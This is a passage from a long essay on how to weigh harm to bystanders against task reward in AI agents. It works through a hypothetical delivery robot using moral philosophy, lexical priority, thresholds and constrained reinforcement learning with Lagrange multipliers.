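Perhaps the robot can use the customer's prerogative. If he may hurry through the market to fetch his parcel, it seems odd that he would lose this permission by sending a robot. Bennett (1989), in *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, reads Scheffler's prerogative as covering everything a person naturally wants, including another person's well-being at the expense of the general good. A friend who fetches the parcel out of affection could therefore rely on her own prerogative. It is much less clear that a robot naturally wants anything, since engineers wrote its objective.

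The case against borrowing is stronger, though it isn't conclusive.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains that a permission of this kind can belong to one person even though others may not help him act on it. Scale also matters, because a customer can run only so many errands in a day, while a firm can send ten thousand robots through the market, largely for its own profit. And getting a parcel two minutes sooner is hardly a commitment central to someone's life. Even if the customer's prerogative extends to the robot, it permits the robot no more than it permits the customer, and the no-harm version rules out the shortcut whenever the detour is open.

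### Rights against being harmed

Philippa Foot and Warren Quinn thought that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, because rights against interference are stronger than rights to aid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains Quinn's argument that a woman's body is hers only if her say over it can outweigh other people's greater needs. On his view, if others may injure her whenever they gain more than she loses, her body in effect belongs to the community.

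With a weight of 1, a pedestrian has no such say, because she is protected only when she would lose more than the customer would gain. With a weight of 5, the robot can impose a loss on her only if the customer gains more than five times as much. Quinn's argument supports some weight above 1 but doesn't determine which, and the robot takes the detour at any weight up to 8.

Quinn imagines a passenger who could stop a train before it hits someone tied to the track, but lets it run because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thinks the passenger kills, because the train is acting as his agent. By the same reasoning, a firm that lets its robot roll into a shopper so that a parcel arrives on time has harmed her, rather than merely allowed the robot to harm her.

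James Rachels argued that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath, while Jones, who had planned to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning and watches. Their behaviour seems equally bad. If Rachels is right, harm and help should get the same weight.

Kagan replied that one pair of cases can't show this. The inference assumes that each morally relevant factor adds the same amount in every situation, but a factor might matter in one context and not in another. His objection applies equally to a caring coefficient, which makes the same assumption. With a fixed $w$, a pedestrian's lost minute counts equally against a delivery of shoes and a delivery of stolen goods if both save the customer the same amount of time.

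Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), treated rights as limits on how anyone may pursue a goal. No finite weight can represent such a limit. If every lost minute violated a right, the robot couldn't take the detour or even leave the depot, so a constraint must cover some harms, such as knocking people over, but not others, such as making them step aside.

It also matters which right the constraint protects. The encyclopedia's article on deontology describes an influential version based on a right not to be used as a means without one's consent. This right would forbid a robot from running into somebody to stop itself. But a robot that hurries through a market isn't using the shoppers, since it would go faster if they weren't there. This right alone doesn't forbid the shortcut, so the choice depends on ordinary weighing.

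Absolute constraints are hard to accept when the stakes are very high. Rawling, in *Deontology*, describes *threshold constraints*, which forbid an act only up to a certain point. One simple version lets the robot cause harm $H$ only if the benefit $B$ satisfies

$$
B \ge H + T .
$$

If $T$ is 1,000 minutes, no ordinary parcel could justify a collision, though an organ for transplant might. The benefit must be at least 1,006 minutes for a harm of 6 minutes, or about 168 times the harm, but 1,500 minutes for a harm of 500, or only 3 times the harm. A fixed threshold therefore gives the least protection, relative to the harm, against the worst injuries. Making $T$ grow in proportion to $H$ solves this, but the rule is then equivalent to a constant weight above 1.

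Any constraint against harming people also faces the paradox of deontology. If harming people is so bad, why not harm one person to stop others from harming two? An agent that maximises a weighted sum will harm one person to prevent harm to another whenever that raises the sum. For example, the gardening agent built a fence to stop Bob from trampling Alice's flowers, which forced him to take the long way round.

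Defenders of constraints answer that each agent has a duty not to cause harm itself, which differs from a goal of reducing harm in general. A designer could follow this view by counting only the harm that the robot causes. Critics find such concern for one's own record self-centred. It has at least a practical justification in robots, because a robot that injures one person to save two relies completely on its own forecast.

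### What a stallholder could reject

Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism (*What We Owe to Each Other*, 1998), an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Scanlon compares people's objections one at a time and doesn't add them up, so it matters how the harm is spread. If a single shopper loses all 6 minutes, her objection to the shortcut is stronger than the customer's objection to arriving 2 minutes later. But the shortcut may be acceptable if twelve shoppers lose half a minute each, because none of them has as strong an objection as the customer, even though together they lose more time than the customer saves.

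But a principle covers every trip, not just one. Suppose robots delay a stallholder who never orders parcels by half a minute on 300 days a year, for a total of 150 minutes. A customer who orders 20 parcels a year would lose only 40 minutes if the robots always took the detour. The stallholder can reasonably reject a principle that allows the shortcut, and the firm can't reply that everything evens out, because she never benefits from faster delivery. The firm could pay her, or rotate its robots among several markets so that no one person bears most of the delay. Rotation would answer her objection without reducing total harm, so a coefficient on total harm can't account for its benefit.

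Contractualism therefore supports something closer to the worst-case term that Alamdari and colleagues tested than to a weight on the total. The obvious difficulty is that if different people's losses don't add up, a robot would be allowed to delay a million people by half a minute each to save one customer 2 minutes. Some philosophers who reject simple addition still think the number of people matters when the individual losses are similar, but half a minute and 2 minutes may not be similar enough.

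Harsanyi thought that people would choose utilitarianism if they made a social contract without knowing who they would be. That would bring the weight back to 1. The stallholder does know who she is, and much of the disagreement is about whether she may use that knowledge.

### Averaging the answers

A designer who is unsure which of these arguments is right might try averaging their weights. If she gives equal credence to weights of 0.4 and 10, the average is 5.2. She could also write the same views as values of $M$, 2.5 and 0.1, which average 1.3 and give a weight of about 0.77. Scaling each view's reward and harm weights to sum to one before averaging gives about 1.5, and averaging the SVO angles gives about 1.3. If the detour is closed, the robot gives up with a weight of 5.2 but drives through the market with any of the other three. The difference comes only from the notation, since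 the moral views are the same in each case.

An absolute constraint against harming bystanders is a worse problem for averaging because no finite weight can represent it. Even a one-in-a-million credence in the constraint would make the average weight infinite and keep the robot in the depot.

Averaging also misrepresents Scheffler's view, because it treats a permission to give harm less weight as a recommendation to do so. A prerogative with $M = 2.5$ permits a weight of 0.4 but doesn't recommend it, and someone who accepts the prerogative can act on a weight of 1 without doing anything wrong.

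Averaging how good each option is according to each view makes more sense, but it requires a common unit for rival moral theories. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues designed variance normalisation to provide one, but it can't help with a constraint that only sorts options into allowed and forbidden.

The designer can often avoid averaging by looking for an option that most of the views accept. When all three routes are open, the detour is best on impartial and efficiency grounds. Scheffler's prerogative permits it, and so does any right against harm with a weight of up to 8. Only a ban on even trivial delays clearly rules it out, although a contractualist might side with the customer if the harm were spread thinly enough.

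When the detour is closed, no option has such broad support. On an impartial view the shortcut is better, because it gives a net gain of 4 minutes, but a right against harm with a weight of 2 is enough to make the robot give up. The designer must then decide whether Quinn was right that a shopper's say over her own body can outweigh a larger gain to someone else.

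## Should avoiding harm come strictly before the task?

A designer who thinks that no parcel justifies hurting a shopper can rank the two objectives instead of weighing them. Under *lexical priority*, the agent first finds the options that harm bystanders least, then uses task reward only to break ties among them. The name comes from dictionaries, which sort words by their first letter and use the second letter only when the first letters match. Lexical priority resembles an absolute moral constraint but demands more, since the agent must minimise harm, not just respect people's rights.

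If avoiding harm comes strictly before the task, the robot in the delivery example abandons the delivery, because the shortcut delays pedestrians by 6 minutes and the detour delays them by 1 minute. It would still abandon the delivery if the detour delayed one pedestrian by a second and the parcel contained insulin.

*Thresholded lexical ordering* is less demanding. The designer picks a level of harm $t$, and the agent treats all options at or below that level as equally harmful. The agent first minimises $\max(H, t)$, where $H$ is the harm an option does, and then maximises task reward. With a threshold of one minute, the shortcut counts as 6 minutes of harm and the other two options count as 1 minute each. The detour and giving up tie, and the robot takes the detour because it saves the customer 8 minutes. If roadworks close the detour, the robot gives up rather than taking the shortcut.

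A designer can instead allow some *slack*, measured from the best result available. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with travel times. A threshold is like needing to arrive within 30 minutes, while slack is like accepting a trip up to 20% slower than the fastest. The difference matters when every option does harm. Suppose the robot has stopped in a doorway and the least harmful way out delays somebody by 3 minutes. No way out meets a threshold of 1 minute, so the robot must take the least harmful one, whereas 1 minute of slack lets it choose any way out that delays somebody by up to 4 minutes.

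### The axiom that strict priority drops

Strict priority breaks one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions for consistent choice. It satisfies three of them: the agent can compare any two gambles, its preferences don't run in circles, and mixing two gambles with the same third gamble in the same proportion doesn't change which is better. The fourth is *continuity*. If $p$ is better than $q$ and $q$ is better than $r$, there must be some probability $\alpha$ at which

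$$
\alpha p + (1-\alpha)\, r \;\approx\; q ,
$$

where $\approx$ means "equally good". Let $p$ be a quick delivery, $q$ a slow delivery and $r$ a pedestrian's death. Continuity implies that a small enough chance of the death is an acceptable price for speed. That sounds callous, but most people accept it whenever they drive somewhere they could have walked.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, replace continuity with an axiom they call Safety First. There is an unsafe outcome $o^{\dagger}$ so bad that, for any safe gambles $p$ and $q$ and any probability $\varepsilon > 0$,

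$$
\varepsilon\, o^{\dagger} + (1-\varepsilon)\, p \;\prec\; q .
$$

Under Safety First, any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than any safe gamble. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that representing preferences without continuity requires a list of numbers, which the agent compares in order. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two numbers are enough in this case, the probability of staying safe and the expected reward if the agent does.

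They also work out how these numbers build up over time. If $e$ is the next event and $\tau$ is everything that follows it, then before any accident

$$
u(e\cdot\tau) = \big(\,u_1(\tau),\;\; (1+u_1(\tau))\,r(e) + \gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau)\,\big),
$$

where $u_1$ is minus the probability of an accident and $u_2$ keeps track of reward. Because $1+u_1$ is the probability of staying safe from then on, a reward of 10 counts as only 8 if a 20% chance of an accident follows it.

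This two-number version treats all unsafe outcomes as equally bad. If both a bruise and a death count as unsafe, the agent prefers a 1% chance of killing someone to a 2% chance of bruising someone. A designer can fix this by adding levels, with deaths above bruises, but then the slightest reduction in the risk of a death outweighs any number of bruises. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexical objectives suit only cases where the objectives "cannot be traded off", and that such cases may be uncommon in practice.

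### When a large weight does the same job

The delivery robot also gives up at any caring coefficient above 8, so a finite weight can reproduce strict priority here. This works whenever the agent chooses among finitely many policies. Let $R$ be the gap between the highest and lowest task reward, and let $\delta$ be the smallest nonzero difference in harm between any two policies. Switching to a less harmful policy loses at most $R$ and avoids at least $\delta$, so any weight

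$$
w > \frac{R}{\delta}
$$

leads to the same choice as strict priority. For the robot, $R$ is 10 minutes of the customer's time and $\delta$ is 1 minute of harm, so the formula gives 10, a little more than the robot needs.

The method fails if $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small, as it can when harm is a matter of chance. Suppose the detour has a probability $p$ of delaying a pedestrian by one minute and otherwise harms nobody. The robot gives up only if $w$ exceeds $8/p$, which is 8,000 for a one-in-a-thousand chance and 8 million for a one-in-a-million chance. Under strict priority it gives up whenever $p$ is above zero, so no finite weight produces the same behavior for every $p$.

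Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, handle this by choosing a smallest difference that counts. Their simulated dilemmas rank several moral norms, score the agent from 0 to 1 on each, and combine the scores in a weighted sum. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and each higher norm has a weight of

$$
w_{i-1} = \frac{1 + \sum_{j \ge i} w_j}{\beta},
$$

where $\beta$ is the smallest difference that counts. With $\beta = 0.01$ and two norms, the weights are 200 and 1. A third norm on top would need a weight of 20,200. With the two-norm weights, an agent can still accept a 0.4% higher chance of breaking the top norm in return for a perfect score on the lower one.

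Strict priority protects bystanders even when the robot greatly overestimates its task reward, which a large weight may not do. If a software fault makes the robot believe that the shortcut saves 10,000 minutes, a robot with a coefficient of 100 drives through the market, because 10,000 exceeds 600. A robot under strict priority still gives up. But under strict priority, an error of a thousandth of a minute in the robot's estimate of harm can override any amount of task reward.

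### How agents learn an ordering

Many agents learn by estimating the total reward they can expect after taking each action in each state, called the action's *Q-value*. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives the agent a separate set of Q-values for each objective. If avoiding harm comes first, the agent keeps only the actions whose Q-value for that objective is within a small tolerance of the best, then picks the one with the highest Q-value for the task. It applies the same filter when it estimates future reward, so it doesn't expect task reward from actions it will later rule out.

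Skalse and colleagues prove that this method finds the right policy in a finite world if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the tolerance is smaller than the gap between any two actions' true values. Designers usually can't know that gap in advance. If the tolerance $\tau$ is too large, the loss on the first objective can approach $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, a tolerance of 0.1 minutes per decision can cause up to 10 minutes of extra harm.

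The second method adjusts the policy directly. It reduces harm until progress stops, then improves task performance while penalising any increase in harm. At each step it updates the policy using a weighted sum of the two objectives, and it raises the weight on harm whenever harm exceeds its earlier level. An agent can therefore learn a strict ordering with weights that change during training. Neither method guarantees safety while the agent is still learning.

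They tested the methods in three simulations, with ten training runs each. The results were mixed:

- In a cart-balancing task with a forbidden zone, the Q-value method was quite safe and earned about as much as agents that ignored safety.
- In a gridworld that pushed the agent in a random direction 10% of the time, the same method was the safest of those tested but earned no reward at all. The policy-based versions were less safe but earned the most.
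- At a busy road junction, every method had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, yet all of them got better at reaching the destination.

Skalse and colleagues say that their algorithms "fail gracefully" at the junction, because they move on to the second objective when the first is too hard. But the other drivers then share the junction with a car that keeps going even though it hasn't learned to avoid them.

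Thresholds make learning harder. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a standard definition, under which the agent treats any Q-value above a threshold $\tau$ as equal to $\tau$. Ordinary Q-learning updates its estimates with the Bellman equation, which adds an action's immediate reward to the value of the best action in the next state. This assumes that the best next action doesn't depend on how the agent reached that state, but under a threshold it can. Suppose the robot may delay pedestrians by at most one minute per trip, and on some days it causes the full delay at a crowded first corner. It should then take a harmless street at the second corner, though on other days it can take a faster street that delays pedestrians by a minute. A robot that knows only its location can't tell which street to take. Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out that a policy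 may need to depend on the reward already received, whether the agent learns Q-values or adjusts its policy directly.

Tercan and Prabhu found another failure in a small maze where reaching the goal comes first and avoiding penalty tiles comes second. The agent is rewarded for reaching the goal only when it arrives. If it discounts later rewards, only the last step before the goal meets the threshold, so everywhere else it pursues only the goal and ignores the tiles. If it doesn't discount, every action meets the threshold because the agent can always reach the goal later, so it has no incentive ever to go there.

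Their remedy adjusts the policy directly, improving the most important objective that is still below its threshold and moving only in directions that should not worsen more important ones. In a maze, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time when avoiding penalties came first, compared with 4 of 10 when reaching the goal came first. Because some runs fall short, an engineer would have to train several robots and test each one before trusting any of them in a market.

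### Early tests and a smoother rule

In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) tested several rules based on lexical ordering. Their agents had one reward for the task and another for leaving the surroundings as they were. The second reward depended on changes in the environment's state, so an agent that undid a change could recover the reward it had lost. The researchers had a separate measure of what they really wanted, which they used to score the agents but never showed them.

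| Test | Quick way | Careful way | Hidden penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | 6 moves, leaving doors open | 8 moves, closing them | 10 for leaving a door open |
| Box | push it into a corner for good | take more steps and push it where it can come back | 25 for each wall it touches |
| Bottles | carry two, with a 10% chance of dropping one on each tile | carry one at a time | 50 for each bottle left behind |

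The bottle test came in two versions, one with bottles that broke and one with bottles that the agent could pick up again.

The experiments showed that a strict rule handles noisy estimates badly. If two routes are equally harmless but the agent estimates their harm at 0.01 and 0.02, the rule picks the first even when the second is far better for the task. The same error would barely change a weighted sum. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, later examined a related weakness, sensitivity to overestimated values.

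Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, replaced the threshold with a curve. Their agent adds up $f(x)$ over its objectives, where

$$
f(x) =
\begin{cases}
\ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0\\
1 - e^{-x} & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

Each additional unit of gain adds less to the score than the last, while each additional unit of loss subtracts much more. In the delivery example, the shortcut scores $\ln 11 + 1 - e^{6}$, or about −400. The detour scores 0.48 and giving up scores 0, so the robot takes the detour without needing a threshold. But if its engineers measure time in seconds instead of minutes, the detour's one minute of harm scores $1 - e^{60}$ and the robot gives up.

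Smith and colleagues ran the same gridworlds nine times, once with the original rewards and eight times with either the task reward or the safety reward multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. They report that agents using their curve learned faster than agents using the thresholded rule. Speed matters if an agent learns among real people, because it does harm while it learns.

### Rebels and trolleys

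More recent tests show how much a strict rule can reduce an agent's performance on its task. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) built five rescue agents and ran each on the same 1,000 random maps. Each map was a 20-by-20 grid with five victims and five hazard zones. The user assigned the agent one victim, and any victim the agent didn't reach within 45 units of time was lost. A moral norm forbade entering hazard zones. Entering a hazard square took six units of time in one condition and the usual one unit in the other.

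| Agent | What it does | Assigned rescues, hazards slow | Assigned rescues, hazards not slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | only the assigned rescue | 73% | 100% |
| Utilitarian | also picks up nearby victims if its score rises | lowest of the five | 63% |
| Deontic | the assigned rescue, avoiding hazards | 81% | 81% |
| Combined | picks up nearby victims, avoiding hazards | low | 51% |
| Dutiful | the same, but only if it can still reach the assigned victim | 81% | 81% |

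The three agents that followed the norm never entered a hazard zone. When crossing a hazard zone took no extra time, obeying the norm lowered the completion rate from 100% to 81%. When crossing was slow, obeying the norm raised the rate from 73% to 81%, because the longer route around was often quicker. A strict rule can therefore help or hinder the task, depending on where the agent works.

The dutiful agent uses something close to a lexical ordering, putting the norm first, then the assignment, then help for others. It also rescued the most people when hazards were slow. When they weren't, it rescued an average of 1.54 victims per map, compared with 1.36 for the combined agent. Keeping a commitment may not always save more people, because the utilitarian and combined agents looked only one pick-up ahead, and a better planner might have overtaken the dutiful one. The agents could also avoid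 all violations because the hazards, unlike pedestrians, stayed in place and could be driven around.

Rosen and colleagues tested agents on trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless the agent pulls a lever or pushes somebody onto the track. The agents earned task reward for reaching a goal square. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for following the ranked norms in two of the scenarios. The top norm is to minimise human deaths in the first scenario and not to harm a human directly in the second, where the agent can also sacrifice itself.

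| Training method | Standard lever | Push, lever or self-sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.037 | 0.192 |
| Task reward minus a fixed penalty | 0.935 | 0.996 |
| Penalty that adjusts to meet a limit | 0.024 | 0.625 |
| Limit enforced at each update | 0.890 | 0.849 |
| Random actions | 0.297 | 0.955 |

The fixed penalty did best in all 14 combinations of scenario and norms that Rosen and colleagues report. That is encouraging for a fixed caring coefficient, but the comparison favours it because the penalty and the final score use the same weights. They also didn't test an algorithm designed for lexical priority, an approach they describe as "comparatively under-benchmarked". The random agent scored 0.955, probably because an agent that wanders about seldom pushes anyone. This is a warning about strict norms in general, because an agent can follow the top norm without doing anything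 useful.

### Does strict priority paralyse the agent?

Almost anything a robot does carries some risk to somebody. Even on an empty street, a child could run out from behind a parked car. A robot that puts avoiding harm strictly before its task would therefore never leave the depot if staying there were even slightly safer. If staying also carries a risk, such as a battery fire, the robot has to choose the smaller risk, even if the difference is one in a billion. Task reward would affect its choice only when the risks were exactly equal, which almost never happens.

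Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) describe the same problem in technical terms in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In an unpredictable environment, even the safest policy may lead to a violation from a large share of states, so a test that demands zero risk is "too conservative and impractical". They instead estimate the probability that the safest policy will fail from each state. The higher this probability, the more the objective favours reducing harm over earning reward. This allows the robot to act, but it brings back a trade-off between harm and reward. Smith and colleagues add that the problem grows with the number of protected objectives, because with dozens of them nearly every action makes at least one worse, and doing nothing is usually the preferred option.

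A threshold avoids paralysis, since the robot takes the detour if one minute of harm is acceptable. But the robot ignores any harm below the threshold. Given a harmless route and one that delays pedestrians by 59 seconds, it takes the harmful one if that saves the customer one second. A tiny difference can also cancel the delivery, because the robot gives up if the detour delays pedestrians by 61 seconds. The designer also has to justify choosing one minute, which is no easier than justifying a weight.

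Ignoring tiny probabilities has a similar appeal, but small risks add up across a fleet. People don't usually stay at home because of a one-in-a-billion danger, and a robot could likewise treat any risk of death below one in a million as zero. Ten thousand robots that each make ten trips a day, however, make 36.5 million trips a year. If each trip's risk is just below one in a million, the rule ignores about 36 deaths a year. Applying the cutoff to the fleet's total risk for the year would count those deaths, but almost any fleet would exceed one in a million and have to stay in the depot. A cutoff that works for a fleet has to be much higher, and its designer has to say openly how large a risk of death the service is worth.

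The designer could also reserve strict priority for grave harms and weigh the rest. This removes the absurdity of cancelling an insulin delivery to spare someone a second's delay. It doesn't remove the paralysis, because a moving robot is more likely to kill someone than a parked one. The designer must also draw a line between grave and ordinary harm. If a broken wrist falls just below the line and a broken leg just above it, the robot must accept any number of broken wrists to avoid the smallest extra risk of a broken leg.

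Combining the replies works better than any one of them. The firm could cap the fleet's yearly risk of serious injury and use an ordinary coefficient for delays and bumps. If the cap is a threshold in a lexical ordering, robots that can't meet it must still get the risk as low as possible before they take parcels into account. On a normal day, when the risk is below the cap, the robots use the coefficient to choose which street to take.

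## Can a limit on harm replace the weight?

A firm that caps serious injuries and weighs lesser harms still has to choose a weight. It could instead cap all harm and drop the weight. The agent then has a *harm budget*, an upper limit on expected harm, and earns as much task reward as it can within that limit. But every budget implies a weight, which the firm can calculate.

### The price inside a limit

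The standard model is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which Eitan Altman introduced in 1999, according to Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*. At each step $t$ the agent receives a task reward $r_t$ and a separate harm score $h_t$, and it looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$
\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t h_t\Big] \le d .
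$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ applies to harm too. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision 69 steps into a trip uses half as much of the budget as the same collision at the start.

Suppose the delivery robot may make pedestrians lose at most 3 minutes per trip on average. They lose 6 minutes when it takes the shortcut and 1 minute when it takes the detour, so it can't take the shortcut every time, but always taking the detour would keep it well under the limit. The best policy mixes the two. If the robot takes the shortcut on a share $p$ of its trips, pedestrians lose $1 + 5p$ minutes on average, which reaches the limit when $p = 0.4$. The customer then saves an average of $8 + 2p = 8.8$ minutes per trip.

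Loosening the limit by one minute would let the robot raise $p$ by 0.2 and save the customer another 0.4 minutes. That 0.4 is the limit's *shadow price*, the task reward gained per unit of loosening.

| Limit $d$ | Best policy | Customer saves | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | detour half the time, otherwise give up | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | shortcut 40%, detour 60% | 8.8 | 0.4 |
| above 6 | always the shortcut | 10 | 0 |

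The prices 0.4 and 8 are also the caring coefficients at which the robot switches routes when it has no limit.

Training programs find the price with a method named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. Write $R$ and $H$ for expected task reward and expected harm, and subtract a charge for exceeding the limit:

$$
L(\pi,\lambda) = R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(H(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0 .
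$$

If an opponent picks the multiplier $\lambda$ to make this score as low as possible, the agent's best choice is the best policy that respects the limit. If the agent exceeds the limit, the opponent can lower the score without bound by raising $\lambda$. If the agent stays within the limit, the opponent can do no better than set $\lambda$ to zero, which leaves $R$.

When the agent may randomise, the answer is the same if the opponent moves first. For the three routes, the agent's best score at each multiplier is

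$$
g(\lambda) = \max\,(10 - 3\lambda,\;\; 8 + 2\lambda,\;\; 3\lambda).
$$

This is 10 at $\lambda = 0$, falls to 8.8 at 0.4, and is back at 10 by $\lambda = 1$. Its lowest point gives both the shadow price and the best reward. The slope of $g$ is $d - H$, where $H$ is the harm the agent does in response to that multiplier, so moving downhill in steps of size $\eta$ gives the update

$$
\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(H - d)\big).
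$$

The multiplier rises when the agent breaches the limit and falls when the agent has budget to spare.

### Why the multiplier has to keep moving

If the engineers replaced the limit with the corresponding fixed coefficient, 0.4, the robot could exceed the permitted harm. At 0.4 the shortcut and the detour score equally, so the robot has no reason to prefer the 40:60 mix to taking the shortcut every time, which would do twice the permitted harm. With a slightly higher or lower coefficient, it takes the same route on every trip.

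Updating the multiplier after every trip solves this. The multiplier $\lambda$ starts at zero. With a step size of 0.03, each shortcut through the market raises it by 0.09 and each detour lowers it by 0.06. It soon cycles through 0.36, 0.45, 0.39, 0.48 and 0.42. The robot takes the shortcut at 0.36 and 0.39 and the detour at the other three values, so the split between shortcuts and detours is exactly 40:60. If the engineers stopped updating at 0.36, the robot would take the shortcut on every trip.

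Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that the problem also arises outside contrived cases. Their agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in another region, and no fixed weighting of rewards produces this behavior. They train a policy that takes the multiplier as an extra input, then keep updating the multiplier while the agent works. Under mild conditions, the long-run averages stay within the limits with probability one. The reward falls short of the best possible by at most $\eta B^2/2$, where $B$ is the furthest any single score can be from its limit. For the delivery robot, this shortfall is at most 0.135 minutes per trip.

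### Is a limit easier to choose than a weight?

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, argue that engineers should state non-negotiable requirements as limits. A limit has the same units as the thing it limits, so engineers needn't put harm and task reward on one scale. In their example, a neural network had to have at least half its parameters set to zero. Finding a suitable penalty weight took seven training runs, whereas a method that adjusts the weight during training needs only one.

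In a second test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. The researchers tried 20 coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average within a percentage point of that target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 brought it that close. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search might have found a coefficient that worked.

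The best argument for a limit, from the bystanders' point of view, is accountability. An engineer who lowers a coefficient can call it routine tuning, but raising a stated limit is a visible decision. A stallholders' association could check a promise of "3 minutes per trip" against records of what happened in the market, but it could do little with a promise of "a coefficient of 0.4".

But a limit lets its designer avoid thinking about the exchange rate. A limit of 1.1 minutes has a shadow price of 0.4 and a limit of 0.9 has a shadow price of 8, so this small change makes a pedestrian's minute count twenty times as much. The shadow price also varies from place to place. In a second town, where the detour saves the customer only 2 minutes instead of 8, the same 3-minute limit has a shadow price of 1.6. By using the same limit in both towns, the firm has treated a pedestrian's time as worth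 four times as much in the second, probably without noticing.

As with a lexical threshold, the agent gives no weight to harm below the limit. Adding a small coefficient on harm alongside the limit would prevent this, but the designer would still have to choose its value.

A limit can also be impossible to meet because every available policy exceeds it. The constrained problem then has no solution, and the multiplier grows without end. Ramirez and colleagues treat this growth as a useful warning. An agent with a thresholded lexical ordering would still get harm as low as it could.

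They accept that penalties suit soft preferences and quantities with no clear threshold. Many of the delivery robot's harms are like this, since nobody can say how many seconds of delay to a pedestrian are too many. The claim that limits are easier to choose is more convincing for injuries, where a firm or regulator can at least argue about a tolerable rate.

### Averages, tails and single trips

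A limit of 3 minutes of harm per trip on average allows a robot to do 6 minutes of harm on two trips in five. It also allows no harm on 999 trips and 3,000 minutes on the next. In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) compare this usual kind of limit with three stricter kinds. This section applies them to the shortcut and the detour.

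| Rule | Share of trips by shortcut | Customer saves |
|---|---|---|
| Harm averages at most 3 minutes | 40% | 8.8 |
| Harm beyond 3 minutes on a trip averages at most 0.3 minutes | 10% | 8.2 |
| At most 5% of trips do more than 3 minutes of harm | 5% | 8.1 |
| No trip does more than 3 minutes of harm | 0% | 8 |

The 5% rule, known as a chance constraint, does not account for how bad the worst trips are, so a robot that killed someone on 4% of its trips would comply. The rule about harm beyond 3 minutes includes the size of each breach. It resembles *conditional value at risk*, a measure from finance that averages the worst outcomes.

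To train such agents, Jiang and colleagues add the harm done so far to what the agent observes, and penalise it only on trips where the total exceeds the limit. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the trip's whole harm. They prove that the agent satisfies a chance constraint whenever

$$
\lambda \ge \frac{R_{\text{free}} - R_{\text{strict}}}{\alpha\, d},
$$

where $R_{\text{free}}$ is the best reward with no limit, $R_{\text{strict}}$ is the best reward if no trip may exceed the limit, and $\alpha$ is the permitted share of breaches. The delivery robot would need a weight of $(10-8)/(0.05 \times 3)$, or about 13. This is very cautious, because any weight above 1/3 already makes the penalised shortcut worse than the detour.

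A limit on the harm per trip can also select routes that no value of $w$ would. Suppose a side street saves the customer 8.5 minutes and delays pedestrians by 3. It beats the shortcut only when $w$ is above 0.5 and beats the detour only when $w$ is below 0.25, so a robot that maximises a weighted sum never uses it. If each trip may do at most 3 minutes of harm, the side street is the best route.

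Even a per-trip limit on collisions may be too loose. Kushwaha and colleagues describe cars that must keep a minimum distance at every moment. Engineers often enforce this requirement with a separate filter that overrides unsafe actions.

### Overshooting during training

The delivery robot's multiplier cycles within a few trips. A neural network responds more slowly, so harm can stay above the limit for long stretches of training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explained the cycling by treating the multiplier as a controller, like the one in a thermostat. The usual update adds up past breaches, which engineers call integral control. The multiplier keeps rising while harm exceeds the limit, so it peaks only when harm is back at the limit. The agent then becomes too cautious, the multiplier falls too far, and harm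 rises again.

Their remedy adds two terms:

$$
\lambda_k = \max\Big(0,\; K_I \sum_{j \le k}(H_j - d) + K_P\,(H_k - d) + K_D\,(H_k - H_{k-1})\Big).
$$

The term with $K_P$ responds to the current breach, and the term with $K_D$ responds to how fast harm is changing. In simulated robot tasks, adding these terms damped the swings and greatly reduced breaches, but it left engineers with three constants to tune instead of one. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces this controller with one that also estimates and cancels disturbances. It was also tested in simulation, whereas an agent that learns in a real market would knock over more people each time it overshot the limit.

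### Harm budgets for language models

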